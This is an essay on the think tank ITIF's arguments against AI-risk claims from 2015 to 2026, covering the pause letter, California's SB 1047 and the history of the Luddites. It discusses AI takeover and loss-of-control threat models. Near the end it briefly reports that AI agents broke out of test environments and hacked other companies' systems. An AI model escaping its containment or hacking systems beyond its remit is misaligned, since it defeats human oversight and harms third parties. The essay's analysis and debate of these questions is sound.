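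The advice to governments also changed. ITIF told them in 2015 to wait for clear harm, but in 2023 Grady and Castro told them to "hit pause on any new legislation or regulations directly targeting generative AI" until the final stage of the cycle. They argued that frightened legislators write bad law. Members of the European Parliament, for example, had proposed last-minute changes to the EU's AI Act that would treat text generators as high-risk. The original bill had assigned risk by use, and the European Commission's impact assessment had not covered generative AI. Italy's data protection authority had banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and the Italian government called the ban unnecessary. Grady and Castro preferred the British approach, which treated a new law on generative AI as premature.

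The 2023 advice is considerably stronger than the 2015 advice, though its complaint about haste is fair. The 2015 test depended on what a technology had done to people, while the 2023 test depends on how the public feels about it. If a serious new harm appeared during Rising Panic, a government following the first rule would act, but one following the second literally would wait. Grady and Castro soften this by adding that where new laws are necessary, they should address "actual harms, not imaginary ones". Their pause also covers only rules aimed at generative AI itself, so ordinary fraud and copyright law would stay in force.

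Even with those exceptions, it is hard to see how a legislator could follow the advice. Nobody can tell during a scare whether it has peaked, and a count of news articles shows the peak only afterward. More seriously, the final stage is defined as the point when most people have stopped being afraid. If a technology kept frightening people for good reasons, it would never reach that stage, and the pause would never end.

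Grady and Castro accept that many people had "legitimate concerns about new technologies", and they count age ratings for films among the ideas that still have merit. They also concede that a risk may have been real even if the harm never appeared, because "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". Henwood makes nearly the same point. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted on the warning, and by that standard some of ITIF's cases may not be false alarms. Alarm can also prompt the adaptation. The musicians won their royalties by refusing to record, when by Grady and Castro's account their fears were already clearly unfounded.

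## ITIF's case against AI-risk claims, from 2016 to today

The panic cycle describes how people come to fear a technology, but it can't show whether a particular technology is dangerous, so ITIF needed a separate argument about AI. Atkinson made one in June 2016, five months after the Luddite Award, in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, a report on five beliefs he considered myths. He told policymakers that AI systems were "no different than shovels or tractors". He thought that critics "driven by fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance" were close to persuading the public otherwise.

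### The five myths

Atkinson answered each myth with what he called the reality:

1. *AI will destroy most jobs.* He expected AI to raise productivity modestly and leave total employment unchanged. When a firm cuts its costs, prices fall or wages rise, and people spend the difference on things that other workers provide.
2. *AI will make us stupid.* Some skills will fade, as riding did after the car arrived, but he said AI would make fewer errors than people do, because otherwise nobody would use it.
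3. *AI will destroy our privacy.* He considered this a question of law, and thought the laws that already governed data would cover AI too.
4. *AI will enable bias and abuse.* An organisation that wants to discriminate can do so without AI, and in most cases he thought the software was less biased than human decision-makers.
5. *Smart machines will take over and potentially exterminate the human race.* He replied that we would be "lucky if smart machines become smart enough to make us a sandwich".

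ITIF's case is persuasive partly because it groups the argument about jobs with the one about extinction. Economists have long made the argument about jobs, and it has a good deal of history behind it. A reader who accepts it may also trust the argument about extinction, which needs entirely different support.

### Why Atkinson thought machines would not take over

Atkinson's case against the extinction myth is short, and he mixed it with mockery of a public "so technophobic" that it took "sci-fi claims" seriously. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

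ITIF's first premise is that technical progress is too slow. It argues that silicon chips are no longer improving as fast as they did, and that progress in AI outside deep learning is "relatively modest".

Premise 2: Virtually all AI is narrow, meaning that each system does one thing well.

The third premise is that machines and human minds are completely different systems, so even much better computers would almost certainly lack human intellect, imagination and adaptability.

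Preliminary conclusion: Nobody is likely to build a machine with human-level intelligence.

Premise 4: Even if people could build such machines, they never would unless the machines were "largely safe, with the benefits outweighing the costs".

Conclusion: Intelligent machines will remain under human control.

(Atkinson made the point about narrow AI in his discussion of jobs, but it belongs here as well.)

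The exception for deep learning weakens the claim about slow progress. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, was the part of the field moving fast in 2016. Three months before the report came out, a deep-learning system had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. People who worried about AI in 2016 did so largely because of deep learning, so modest progress elsewhere was little comfort.

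Atkinson fairly described the AI systems then on sale as narrow, but his forecast needed a reason why AI would stay narrow. The closest he came to giving one was a remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that "we generalize from performance to competence". Brooks meant that when people see a machine do one task well, they credit it with the wider understanding a person would need to do it. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who infers from an impressive demonstration that human-level AI is close, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is unlikely ever to come.

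The difference between machines and minds gives ITIF's case even less support. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain and is far better at arithmetic. At ITIF's debate a year earlier, Russell warned about machines with great foresight and the wrong goals. Such a machine would not need a human imagination. If machines are completely different from us, it should also be harder to predict what they would do with the goals we give them.

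The remaining premise, that nobody would build an unsafe machine, matters most because it is the only one relevant to someone who expects human-level AI. Atkinson supported it by saying that people weigh benefits against costs "with all technologies in the marketplace". But companies sold asbestos and leaded petrol for decades, since the profits came at once and much of the harm came later or fell on other people. For the premise to hold, developers would have to know beforehand whether a machine was safe and resist the fear that a rival might go first. Atkinson argued for neither condition. Developers do have strong commercial reasons not to sell a product they can't control, which gives the premise some support but doesn't show that nobody would ever build an unsafe machine. In any case, Bostrom was worried about developers who sincerely but wrongly believe that their machine is safe.

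In July 2016, shortly before a White House discussion of AI, Atkinson published a shortened version of the report in HuffPost as *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, this time naming his opponents. He quoted Bostrom's image of "a Disneyland without children", a world of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, and explained that the AI "would first kill us all". This misreads the book, which uses the image for a future in which economic competition gradually replaces conscious beings with unconscious machinery. This doesn't require AI to kill anyone. Atkinson also wrote that Musk, Gates and Hawking had expressed concerns about "killer robots", although Gates had talked about superintelligence.

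### The innovation principle

Atkinson wanted governments to follow the innovation principle instead of the precautionary principle. By his definition, this meant assuming that AI "will be fundamentally good" and addressing its risks "if and when they arise, rather than slowing the technology". But in the same report he also called for significantly more public support for AI research, including research to make AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent".

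His main reason was that delaying AI would slow income growth and progress in health care and the environment. He called this loss "enormous". Advocates of caution often leave it out, but if a better diagnostic system would save lives, delaying its approval by a year means more people die.

A simple comparison shows where the disagreement lies. Let *p* be the chance that a restriction prevents a disaster, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, and *C* the cost of the restriction in lost growth and lost medicine. The restriction is worthwhile when

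*p* × *L* > *C*.

Atkinson argued that *C* is large and that *p* is close to zero. For most technologies this is a sensible starting point, because *L* is limited. But extinction would leave no one to deal with problems "when they arise". If *p* is only one in a thousand and the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives. Atkinson would therefore have to show that the disaster is extremely unlikely, and his premises are not nearly strong enough for that.

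The same arithmetic can also be misused to justify restrictions, since anyone can invent a catastrophe, attach a tiny probability to it and demand a ban. ITIF can fairly ask where the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from and whether the proposed restriction would prevent the disaster. Its best arguments in later years are of this kind.

Atkinson also expressed the principle in statistical terms, where a Type I error is a false alarm and a Type II error is a missed danger. He used the terms loosely, to say that AI will cause some errors and eliminate many others. This is true of a medical scanner, whose mistakes doctors can count and compare with their own, but it doesn't help anyone judge the risk of an error that would kill everyone.

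### The pause letter of March 2023

ITIF returned to the subject when the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a pause. According to Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, more than 1,200 people had signed within a day or so, asking companies to wait six months before making AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. They believed that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control", according to a news report reproduced in ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023).

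Castro responded on 29 March, the day the letter made the news, with *The Sky Is Not Falling: Accelerate, Don't Pause, AI Advancements*. He wrote that "Skynet is not on the horizon," referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He said the critics had "no evidence" that systems like GPT-4 posed an unprecedented existential risk, and that many of them had been "parroting doomsday scenarios" for years. He warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage. He thought the real risk for most people was that AI would arrive too late to improve health care, address climate change and prevent accidents.

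Castro's demand for evidence was reasonable, since the signatories relied mostly on what nobody knew about these systems. But not knowing how a system works is a reason for both sides to be less confident. Castro saw the lack of proof of danger as a reason to accelerate, while the signatories wanted to wait because nobody had proved the systems safe. ITIF and its opponents return to this dispute over the burden of proof in every later exchange.

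Other parts of the reply don't address what the letter said. Castro called the letter's comparison of language models to human cloning and eugenics "outrageous", but a footnote in the letter had listed cloning and eugenics as examples of things society had chosen to stop. He ended by dismissing the idea that AI systems would "become self-aware", which neither the pause nor Bostrom's argument depends on. A pause on training more powerful systems would have left hospitals and factories free to use existing ones, so it would have delayed only those benefits that required something better than GPT-4.

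Castro kept up the tone in interviews. The newsletter fasterplease, in *No to the AI Pause*, quotes him on the letter from Musk "and his acolytes". Journalists were sceptical of him in turn. A press report that ITIF reprinted as *AI’s Great “Pause” Debate* (2023) calls ITIF "industry-funded", and Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) calls the Center for Data Innovation "reliably pro-Big Tech". These descriptions are relevant, but they don't refute Castro's arguments, just as Yudkowsky's funding doesn't refute his. Fortune also quotes a more practical objection from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, which people who take the danger seriously can share. Ng thought only governments could enforce a pause, and he didn't trust them to manage technologies they don't understand.

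### The extinction statement and the voluntary commitments

Two months later, a warning came from people who were harder to call enemies of technology. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the task to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed.

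Neither ITIF nor its Center appears to have replied to the statement. That is a pity, because it was a harder case for ITIF than the pause letter. Its signatories asked for no pause, so the arguments about China and lost benefits hardly applied. They also included the heads of leading AI companies, who don't fit easily among the people Grady and Castro had blamed for panics earlier that month, such as threatened old industries and professional critics of technology.

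The Center did respond in July, when seven American AI companies agreed with the White House on voluntary measures to manage the risks of AI. In the Center's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023), Castro and his colleague Hodan Omaar called this "heartening". They preferred such "soft law", which has no legal force, because governments and companies can revise it much faster than a statute. So ITIF accepted that there were AI risks to manage, and its disagreement here was about how to manage them. However, a company can drop a voluntary commitment just when keeping it becomes expensive.

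### Before the Senate

In autumn 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer invited experts to a series of closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Atkinson and Castro each submitted a written briefing that used the panic argument, although neither had come to discuss extinction.

Writing about jobs on 1 November, Atkinson (2023) defended the first of his 2016 replies with more evidence. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, had estimated that new technology put 47 percent of US employment at risk. ITIF compared their scores for each occupation with what happened afterwards and found only a weak correlation of 0.26. Insurance underwriters, whom Atkinson described as the researchers' most endangered occupation, had grown by 16.4 percent by the end of 2021. Recreational therapists, supposedly the safest, had declined by 8.9 percent. Testing a forecast against outcomes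 in this way provides much better evidence than a list of old newspaper headlines. Atkinson also cited a 2018 ITIF analysis that found the lowest-paid jobs were the most likely to be automated. He conceded that this analysis predated large language models, which might affect some office jobs more.

He then moved from jobs to AI in general. He wrote of the call for a moratorium that it was as if "a collective panic has swept a large share of 'experts'", and objected to "techno-panic" over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. He argued that language models were "just software" and that AI could not fight a fire, repair plumbing, teach children or legislate. Much of this list concerns manual work, which is relevant to whether plumbers will keep their jobs but doesn't address the fear that a machine could write computer code or plan an attack.

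Castro (2023) wrote about privacy and legal liability a week later. He told the senators that concerns about AI were "quickly reaching the height of hysteria" and that history showed many of them would fade. Yet he had just listed several ways AI could harm people's privacy, including a recent case in which New Jersey high school students had allegedly made fake nude images of their classmates. He wanted a comprehensive federal privacy law, a national rule on reporting data breaches, and laws against "revenge porn" that would also cover fake images. These are sensible responses to real harms, but the theory that public fear of new technology rises and then fades doesn't strengthen the case for them.

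Castro also proposed that liability should fall mainly on operators, the businesses that use an AI system, rather than on the developers who make the underlying model. A developer can't foresee every use, but a hospital or bank knows what it is using the model for. This works for a faulty medical chatbot but not as well for the harms described in frontier-risk claims, which hold that the most capable systems could cause catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid, the operator is the criminal, and the developer may be the only party able to prevent the attack.

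In 2024 Atkinson and David Moschella, whom he had thanked for comments on the 2016 report, published *Technology Fears and Scapegoats*. They expanded the list from five myths to 40, on subjects including privacy, jobs and AI. The format works for beliefs that statistics can refute, such as the belief that automation has been destroying jobs at a record rate, but it works less well for predictions about a machine that nobody has built.

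### California's two bills

The argument became more concrete in February 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered very large AI models, chiefly those whose training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and aimed to prevent them from going out of control or helping people build weapons or attack critical infrastructure. In ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), Omaar focused on the bill's drafting and hardly disputed these dangers.

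Under the version of the bill Omaar criticised, a developer had to either certify before training began, under penalty of perjury, that the model would not have hazardous capabilities, or go through nine steps. These included building a way to shut down every copy of the model and following all guidance from a national standards agency, a new state agency and other standards bodies, as well as the industry's best practices. Omaar thought that no developer could honestly make the certification and that the guidance might conflict. She also feared that other states would copy the bill with variations. She wrote that the federal government was already doing "commendable work" through its new AI Safety Institute.

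This critique is strong and doesn't depend on any theory of panic, but Omaar's objection to early certification creates a problem for ITIF's other claims. She quoted a paper on regulating such models which found it "very difficult to predict the pace of AI development" and the capabilities that might emerge. If developers can't predict what their next model will do, ITIF could hardly have known in 2015 that fully autonomous machines were "more like a century than a decade" away.

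Wiener amended the bill over the summer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy research institute, the amendments dropped a plan for a new division of state government. The bill still required annual outside audits, safety incident reports and whistleblower protection. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In ITIF's *Governor Newsom’s Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), Castro welcomed the veto and said the safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation". He preferred narrow laws against specific abuses such as deepfakes, and asked Congress to prevent states from legislating on AI.

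In 2025 California passed a milder law on the same subject, and ITIF's response shows how far its position had moved. In *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, Omaar commended several of the law's requirements. Developers must report a catastrophic safety incident within 15 days, or within one day if people could die. The largest developers must also publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel. She called incident reporting "vital" and wrote that the package could have been "imperfect but genuine progress" as a federal law. She also suggested closing a gap in the law by choosing which models to cover based on what they can do rather than how much computing power went into them.

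Two years earlier, Grady and Castro had told governments to pause all new rules aimed at generative AI until the public calmed down. Omaar judged a rule by whether it would help manage "catastrophic AI risks", a phrase she used in earnest. Her main remaining objection was that a state had passed the law. She argued that states would pass conflicting versions and that California can't govern how people elsewhere misuse an AI system. That objection is serious, but ITIF had not been consistent about the substance. SB 1047 also contained incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Castro's statement on the veto credited it for neither.

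In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a federal alternative, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. ITIF's comments on the California bills don't address that proposal directly, but they suggest different views of it. Castro's 2024 request that Congress "preempt future state-level legislative action" would be compatible with a moratorium with no federal rules. Omaar wanted a federal framework with its own safety rules, and thought it would need votes from both parties to last.

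### Superintelligence bans and the events of 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute said more than 15,000 people had signed by 22 October.

Castro objected in *The Dispatch*, an online magazine, and summarised his case on the Center's website that December. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) wrote that such proposals "rest on speculation, not evidence" and that today's AI systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". He recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* covers the op-ed in more detail and reports that he also called a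 ban "unilateral disarmament" and said nobody could enforce it because superintelligence is a form of knowledge, not a single product.

The point about enforcement is the best of these. Castro's remark about today's systems repeats a weakness of ITIF's case in 2015, because the statement concerned systems that did not exist yet. It is also unclear what evidence would satisfy him. If only a working superintelligence could show that superintelligence is dangerous, the evidence would come too late to act on. Monitoring and audits might produce earlier evidence, which is a good reason to want them, but Castro would still need to say what finding would change his mind.

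On 3 September 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, ITIF (2026) called it "a profound mistake". Castro, by then ITIF's president, said that AI's benefits were "already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative", and that China would not stop just because the United States did. He also said that advanced AI raised "real questions" and that Congress should keep strengthening safety research, testing and security work. Calling the risks speculative was a much weaker claim than ITIF's 2016 description of the danger as a myth, since a speculative risk may turn out to be real.

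ITIF said less about the events that had made the subject urgent. Over the summer, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). ITIF's *News Room* lists ten press releases between 31 August and 28 September 2026, on subjects such as satellite broadband, social media and an Amazon lawsuit. Apart from the one on the Sanders–Casar bill, none concerns the risks of advanced AI, and none deals with the incidents, the pauses in training that followed them or the calls to slow down. ITIF may have commented on these elsewhere, but it had responded to the 2023 pause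 letter within a day.

On 28 August, Castro, ITIF's president, did describe one danger on the television channel NewsNation. He said that sophisticated cyberattacks used to require a sophisticated adversary, mostly a foreign state, but that with advanced AI models "someone without many skills" could now launch them. An amateur's attack need not be catastrophic, but Castro was describing how AI makes such attacks easier, and AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure were among the dangers Wiener had written SB 1047 to prevent.

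### Which objections survive if the danger is real

ITIF's objections to AI-risk claims depend on quite different assumptions, and some would hold even if the warnings were correct. ITIF has often put several of them into one short statement, so a reader may mistake them for a single argument.

| ITIF's objection | Main targets | If the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has evidence of existential risk | Pause letter, superintelligence bans | Fails |
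| Developers can't certify a model's abilities before training it | SB 1047 | Stands, and makes the danger harder to manage |
| State laws will conflict | Both California bills | Stands |
| China will carry on | Pause letter, SB 1047, Sanders–Casar bill | Stands against a ban in one country, but not against an agreement that includes China |
| Slower AI costs income and lives | Every proposal to slow AI | Stands, but against a larger loss on the other side |

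If advanced AI is merely powerful, whichever of the United States and China stops developing it first loses, and ITIF is right to oppose a unilateral American halt. But if developers might lose control of it, a Chinese system that escapes control is as bad for China as for everyone else, so both governments have a reason to negotiate. Castro said in 2026 that an American ban would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks", which is close to an argument for a treaty, though he did not draw that conclusion.

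### Others who have used the panic argument

ITIF was not the only think tank to argue against AI-risk claims. A week after the pause letter, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed in *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) to pause "dystopian AI thinking" instead. The post has little in common with Atkinson's comparison of AI to shovels and tractors, because it treats AI as potentially revolutionary for the economy and for security.

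*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, published in May 2024, is the most detailed version of the argument. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology journalism, wrote it with Thierer and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. The paper uses Thierer's 2013 definition of a technopanic and quotes Grady and Castro on how journalists outdo one another. But it does not predict that the fear will fade, and it says explicitly that the word "technopanic" does not imply that a technology is harmless. It focuses on the language of the coverage, from a Google engineer's claim in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient to a *Time* magazine cover in June 2023 about "the end of humanity", and argues that such rhetoric pushes legislators towards extreme laws.

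They also listed signs of the panic, such as religious imagery, references to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping controls with no mention of their costs. Some of their examples are extreme. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, had called for a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Other examples are just arguments. They quoted Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that a superintelligence might drive humanity extinct because it was competent and had the wrong goals, not because it was evil or conscious. The conclusion is alarming, but Tegmark states it calmly and gives a reason. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues would have to show that the reason is bad before they could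 class his statement as extreme rhetoric.

The investor Marc Andreessen went further than any of them in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay. He called the fear of AI a moral panic, and the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, because software doesn't want anything. He also suggested why company heads had signed the extinction statement a week earlier, which ITIF's four drivers of panic did not explain. He borrowed a comparison from Prohibition to divide supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect rules to protect them from competitors. This plausibly explains why an established company might welcome a licensing system, but it explains much less about Hinton and Bengio, who had no such company to protect. Andreessen also had money in AI himself.

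## The reply of the scientists accused, and the defence of the Luddites

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark replied to ITIF on 24 December 2015, three days after the nominations and almost four weeks before the result. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, heads the institute behind both open letters. They credited ITIF with "a distinguished record" of opposing policies based on ignorance of technology, and hoped it would return to that work. Other critics were more concerned with defending the original Luddites than with showing that the scientists weren't Luddites. In 2025, two Princeton computer scientists reached several of the same conclusions about AI policy as ITIF, but did not accuse anyone of hysteria.

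### What Russell and Tegmark argued

Russell and Tegmark wrote that if all the people who had warned about AI were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". They thought these were strange people for ITIF to call enemies of technology. Thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the open letters, and Gates and Musk were famous for building things. Alan Turing, the father of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, the father of control theory, had earlier expressed the same worry.

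The accused scientists could have quoted Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should then expect the machines to take control. Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, returned to Wiener because his warning doesn't depend on a robot becoming conscious and hating people. They describe the danger of deploying a process more intelligent than the people who chose its goals, when nobody may be able to undo the result.

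Pioneers of AI have given this warning too, so the worry isn't limited to people who dislike technology. That doesn't make the warning correct. A pioneer can be wrong about the future of his own field, and thousands of signatures on a letter about research show support for research, not agreement on how large the danger is.

Russell and Tegmark said their goal was to ensure that AI research continued, by guaranteeing that AI stayed beneficial. They mentioned Musk's donation for such work and a further $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation. Musk had said something similar in the television interview that Price quotes, where he warned of "some scary outcomes" and said people should try to make sure the outcomes were good. According to FedScoop, Nate Soares had told ITIF's panel that the field spent thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable, and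 very little time on the kind of problem his institute studied.

The scientists were most annoyed by ITIF's claim that it "should not be debatable" that fully autonomous machines were a long way off. They replied that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that AI researchers' estimates in surveys had ranged from never to not very far off. They complained that Atkinson gave no supporting argument, only a brief misrepresentation of Bostrom that raised "the red herring of self-awareness".

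Russell and Tegmark's best point was about scheduling. If very capable machines are *T* years away and learning to control them takes *S* years, the work has to start within *T* − *S* years. If *T* is 100 and *S* is 30, ITIF is right that nobody needs to hurry. With the same *S*, there are ten years left if *T* is 40, and the work is already late if *T* is 25. They didn't claim to know *T*, but they thought the hardest questions might take decades to answer. If so, it is prudent to start early, even if the answers aren't needed for a long time.

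ITIF could defeat this argument with good reasons for a high *T*, but it gave none for its claim of "more like a century than a decade." Confident assertions of this kind have a poor record even when great scientists make them. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as moonshine. By most accounts, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that an expert's confidence about a distant date is worth little without an argument behind it, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

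Russell and Tegmark also used ITIF's worry about public confidence to support their own case. They thought a visible failure of control would slow AI research more than any warning, and gave the "Flash Crash" as an example. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour while automated trading programs sold to one another. This is a weak example, because regulators responded with new trading halts and automated trading continued. Nuclear power would have been a better example. Italians voted against it in a referendum the year after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its reactors, although the accident happened in another country and in a different type of reactor.

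On autonomous weapons, Russell and Tegmark compared the signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported the bans on biological and chemical weapons. They argued that those bans had neither stopped biology and chemistry from flourishing nor harmed American security, which President Richard Nixon had stressed when he proposed the Biological Weapons Convention. This convincingly answers the fear that banning one use of a science will kill the whole field, but it is less convincing about security. Russell and Tegmark call the bans successful, yet the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An army also gives up little when it renounces germs that may infect its own soldiers, whereas Atkinson expected autonomous weapons to keep soldiers alive. That makes a ban on autonomous weapons harder to agree on and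 more tempting to break.

### What ITIF can say in return

ITIF's best answer is that well-meaning people can do harm by what they say. When it announced the winners, ITIF (2016) argued that alarm about AI "distracts attention from the enormous benefits" and discourages public and private investment. In the same announcement, Atkinson conceded that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites. On this view, Musk's work building rockets makes his warnings more harmful, because the public will believe a frightening remark from him that it would ignore from a pamphleteer. ITIF could add that years of talk about doomsday will make people overreact when the first real accident comes.

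This is a fair answer to the argument from famous names, but it doesn't address the argument that the work has to start early. If it does have to start early, somebody has to explain to funders that it matters because the machines might be dangerous.

Russell and Tegmark were unfair to ITIF on one point. They said it considered long-term safety research unnecessary and perhaps harmful, but Atkinson had backed such work at the June debate. According to ITIF's account, the panelists generally agreed there that researchers should look for ways to make machines perform as designed. Atkinson was more grudging in his 2015 report, so either he had changed his mind since June or, more likely, he wrote less carefully than he spoke. Russell and Tegmark noticed the mismatch and referred readers to the film of the panel.

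In reply to ITIF's fear about research funding, Russell and Tegmark said that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the debate.

### Who the Luddites were

Both sides of that exchange used "Luddite" as an insult. Several other critics objected to this use of the word, arguing that ITIF had the history wrong.

ITIF's (2015) notice of the 2014 awards described Ned Ludd as an Englishman who led a movement to destroy mechanised looms because he feared the Industrial Revolution would ruin his way of life. In *Revenge of the Luddites*, Atkinson and Ezell (2013) had already accused neo-Luddites of wanting to stop innovation "regardless of the benefits".

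Ned Ludd probably never existed. According to the story, he was an apprentice who smashed a knitting frame in a temper a generation before the Luddites. Luddite workers called him General Ludd and signed his name to threatening letters. They broke different machines in different counties, and not always because the machines were new.

The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 among framework knitters, who made stockings at home or in small workshops. They earned their living with the stocking frame, a machine William Lee had invented in 1589. Gizmodo Australia, which was defending Musk, wrote of "Ned Lud's steam-powered looms", but a knitter worked his frame by hand and foot. The knitters objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people who hadn't served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cloth for cheap stockings that soon fell apart. The frame-breakers often smashed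 these employers' frames and spared those of employers who paid the customary rate.

In Yorkshire the machines did threaten a trade. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. The job was skilled and well paid, and the new shearing frames could do the trimming with far fewer people. In 1812 the croppers attacked the mills that used the frames. Crowds in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked power looms the same year. The last big raid was on a lace factory in Loughborough in 1816.

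The Luddites' raids were disciplined. In his 2023 book *Blood in the Machine*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant quotes a description of them by John Blackner of the *Nottingham Review*. According to the extract in Cabinets of Wisdom's reading notes, *Blood in the Machine by Brian Merchant*, parties of six to sixty men went out under a leader with absolute command. He posted guards with swords and guns, sent in the men with hammers, and afterwards called the roll by number.

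In April 1812 a group of Luddites shot dead William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner. Parliament had made frame-breaking punishable by death earlier that year, over Lord Byron's objections in the House of Lords, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York. The historian Eric Hobsbawm pointed out that the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight in Portugal in 1808. Zachary Loeb, a writer on resistance to technology who attacked ITIF's first set of awards, argues in *Warding Off General Ludd* that the movement ended because the army suppressed it, not because its members came to see the merits of innovation. The Luddites are therefore a poor example of ITIF's theory that people lose their fear of a machine by using it.

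### What they wanted

In his 1952 essay "The Machine Breakers", Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal, and knitters who worked in scattered villages could hardly picket one another. Breaking an employer's frames, or threatening to, put pressure on him over wages. Hobsbawm separated this from cases in which workers opposed a machine because it saved labour. He thought even these workers objected to what the machine would do to them, not to progress in general.

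E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), put more weight on law and custom. As Loeb quotes him, the issue was "the 'freedom' of the capitalist to destroy the customs of the trade", whether through machines, factories or wage cuts. Workers had petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws that protected their trades, but Parliament repealed those that covered wool.

Merchant tells the story for readers who worry about today's technology companies. A review of his book in Overland, an Australian literary magazine, says that the Luddites were often skilled technologists who objected to how employers used machinery to shift power over work. They said they opposed "machinery hurtful to commonality", meaning machinery that harmed the common good. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, in the history magazine Origins, also calls them skilled technologists.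 Businesses have long found it useful to caricature the Luddites as enemies of progress. Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites* quotes Microsoft's lawyer, who spoke in the 1998 antitrust hearings of "19th-century reactionaries" who smashed machines to stop the march of progress.

The defence of the Luddites fits the Nottinghamshire knitters very well but the Yorkshire croppers less well, since the croppers did want the shearing frames gone. The popular meaning of "Luddite" therefore has some basis. But ITIF used the word for people who oppose technology out of ignorance or nostalgia. In a statement that ITIF (2015) published with the nominations, Atkinson said the prize would show how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology can stifle progress". Croppers who opposed shearing frames because they expected to lose their living had not misunderstood their self-interest.

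### Wages, and ITIF's answer from the long run

ITIF can accept nearly all of this history and still say the Luddites were wrong in the way that matters. Machinery eventually made ordinary people in Britain far richer than any knitter of 1811, and if the Luddites had succeeded everywhere, their descendants would have been poorer. The argument is about how long the gains took to arrive and who suffered in the meantime, since none of the critics denies that living standards rose.

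Economic historians mostly find that workers' living standards took a long time to improve. Charles Feinstein estimated in 1998 that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Robert Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 37 percent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. He named this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. A knitter who was 25 when the frame-breaking began would have been 54 when the pause ended. Gregory Clark estimated larger gains for workers, and historians still argue about how to measure prices.

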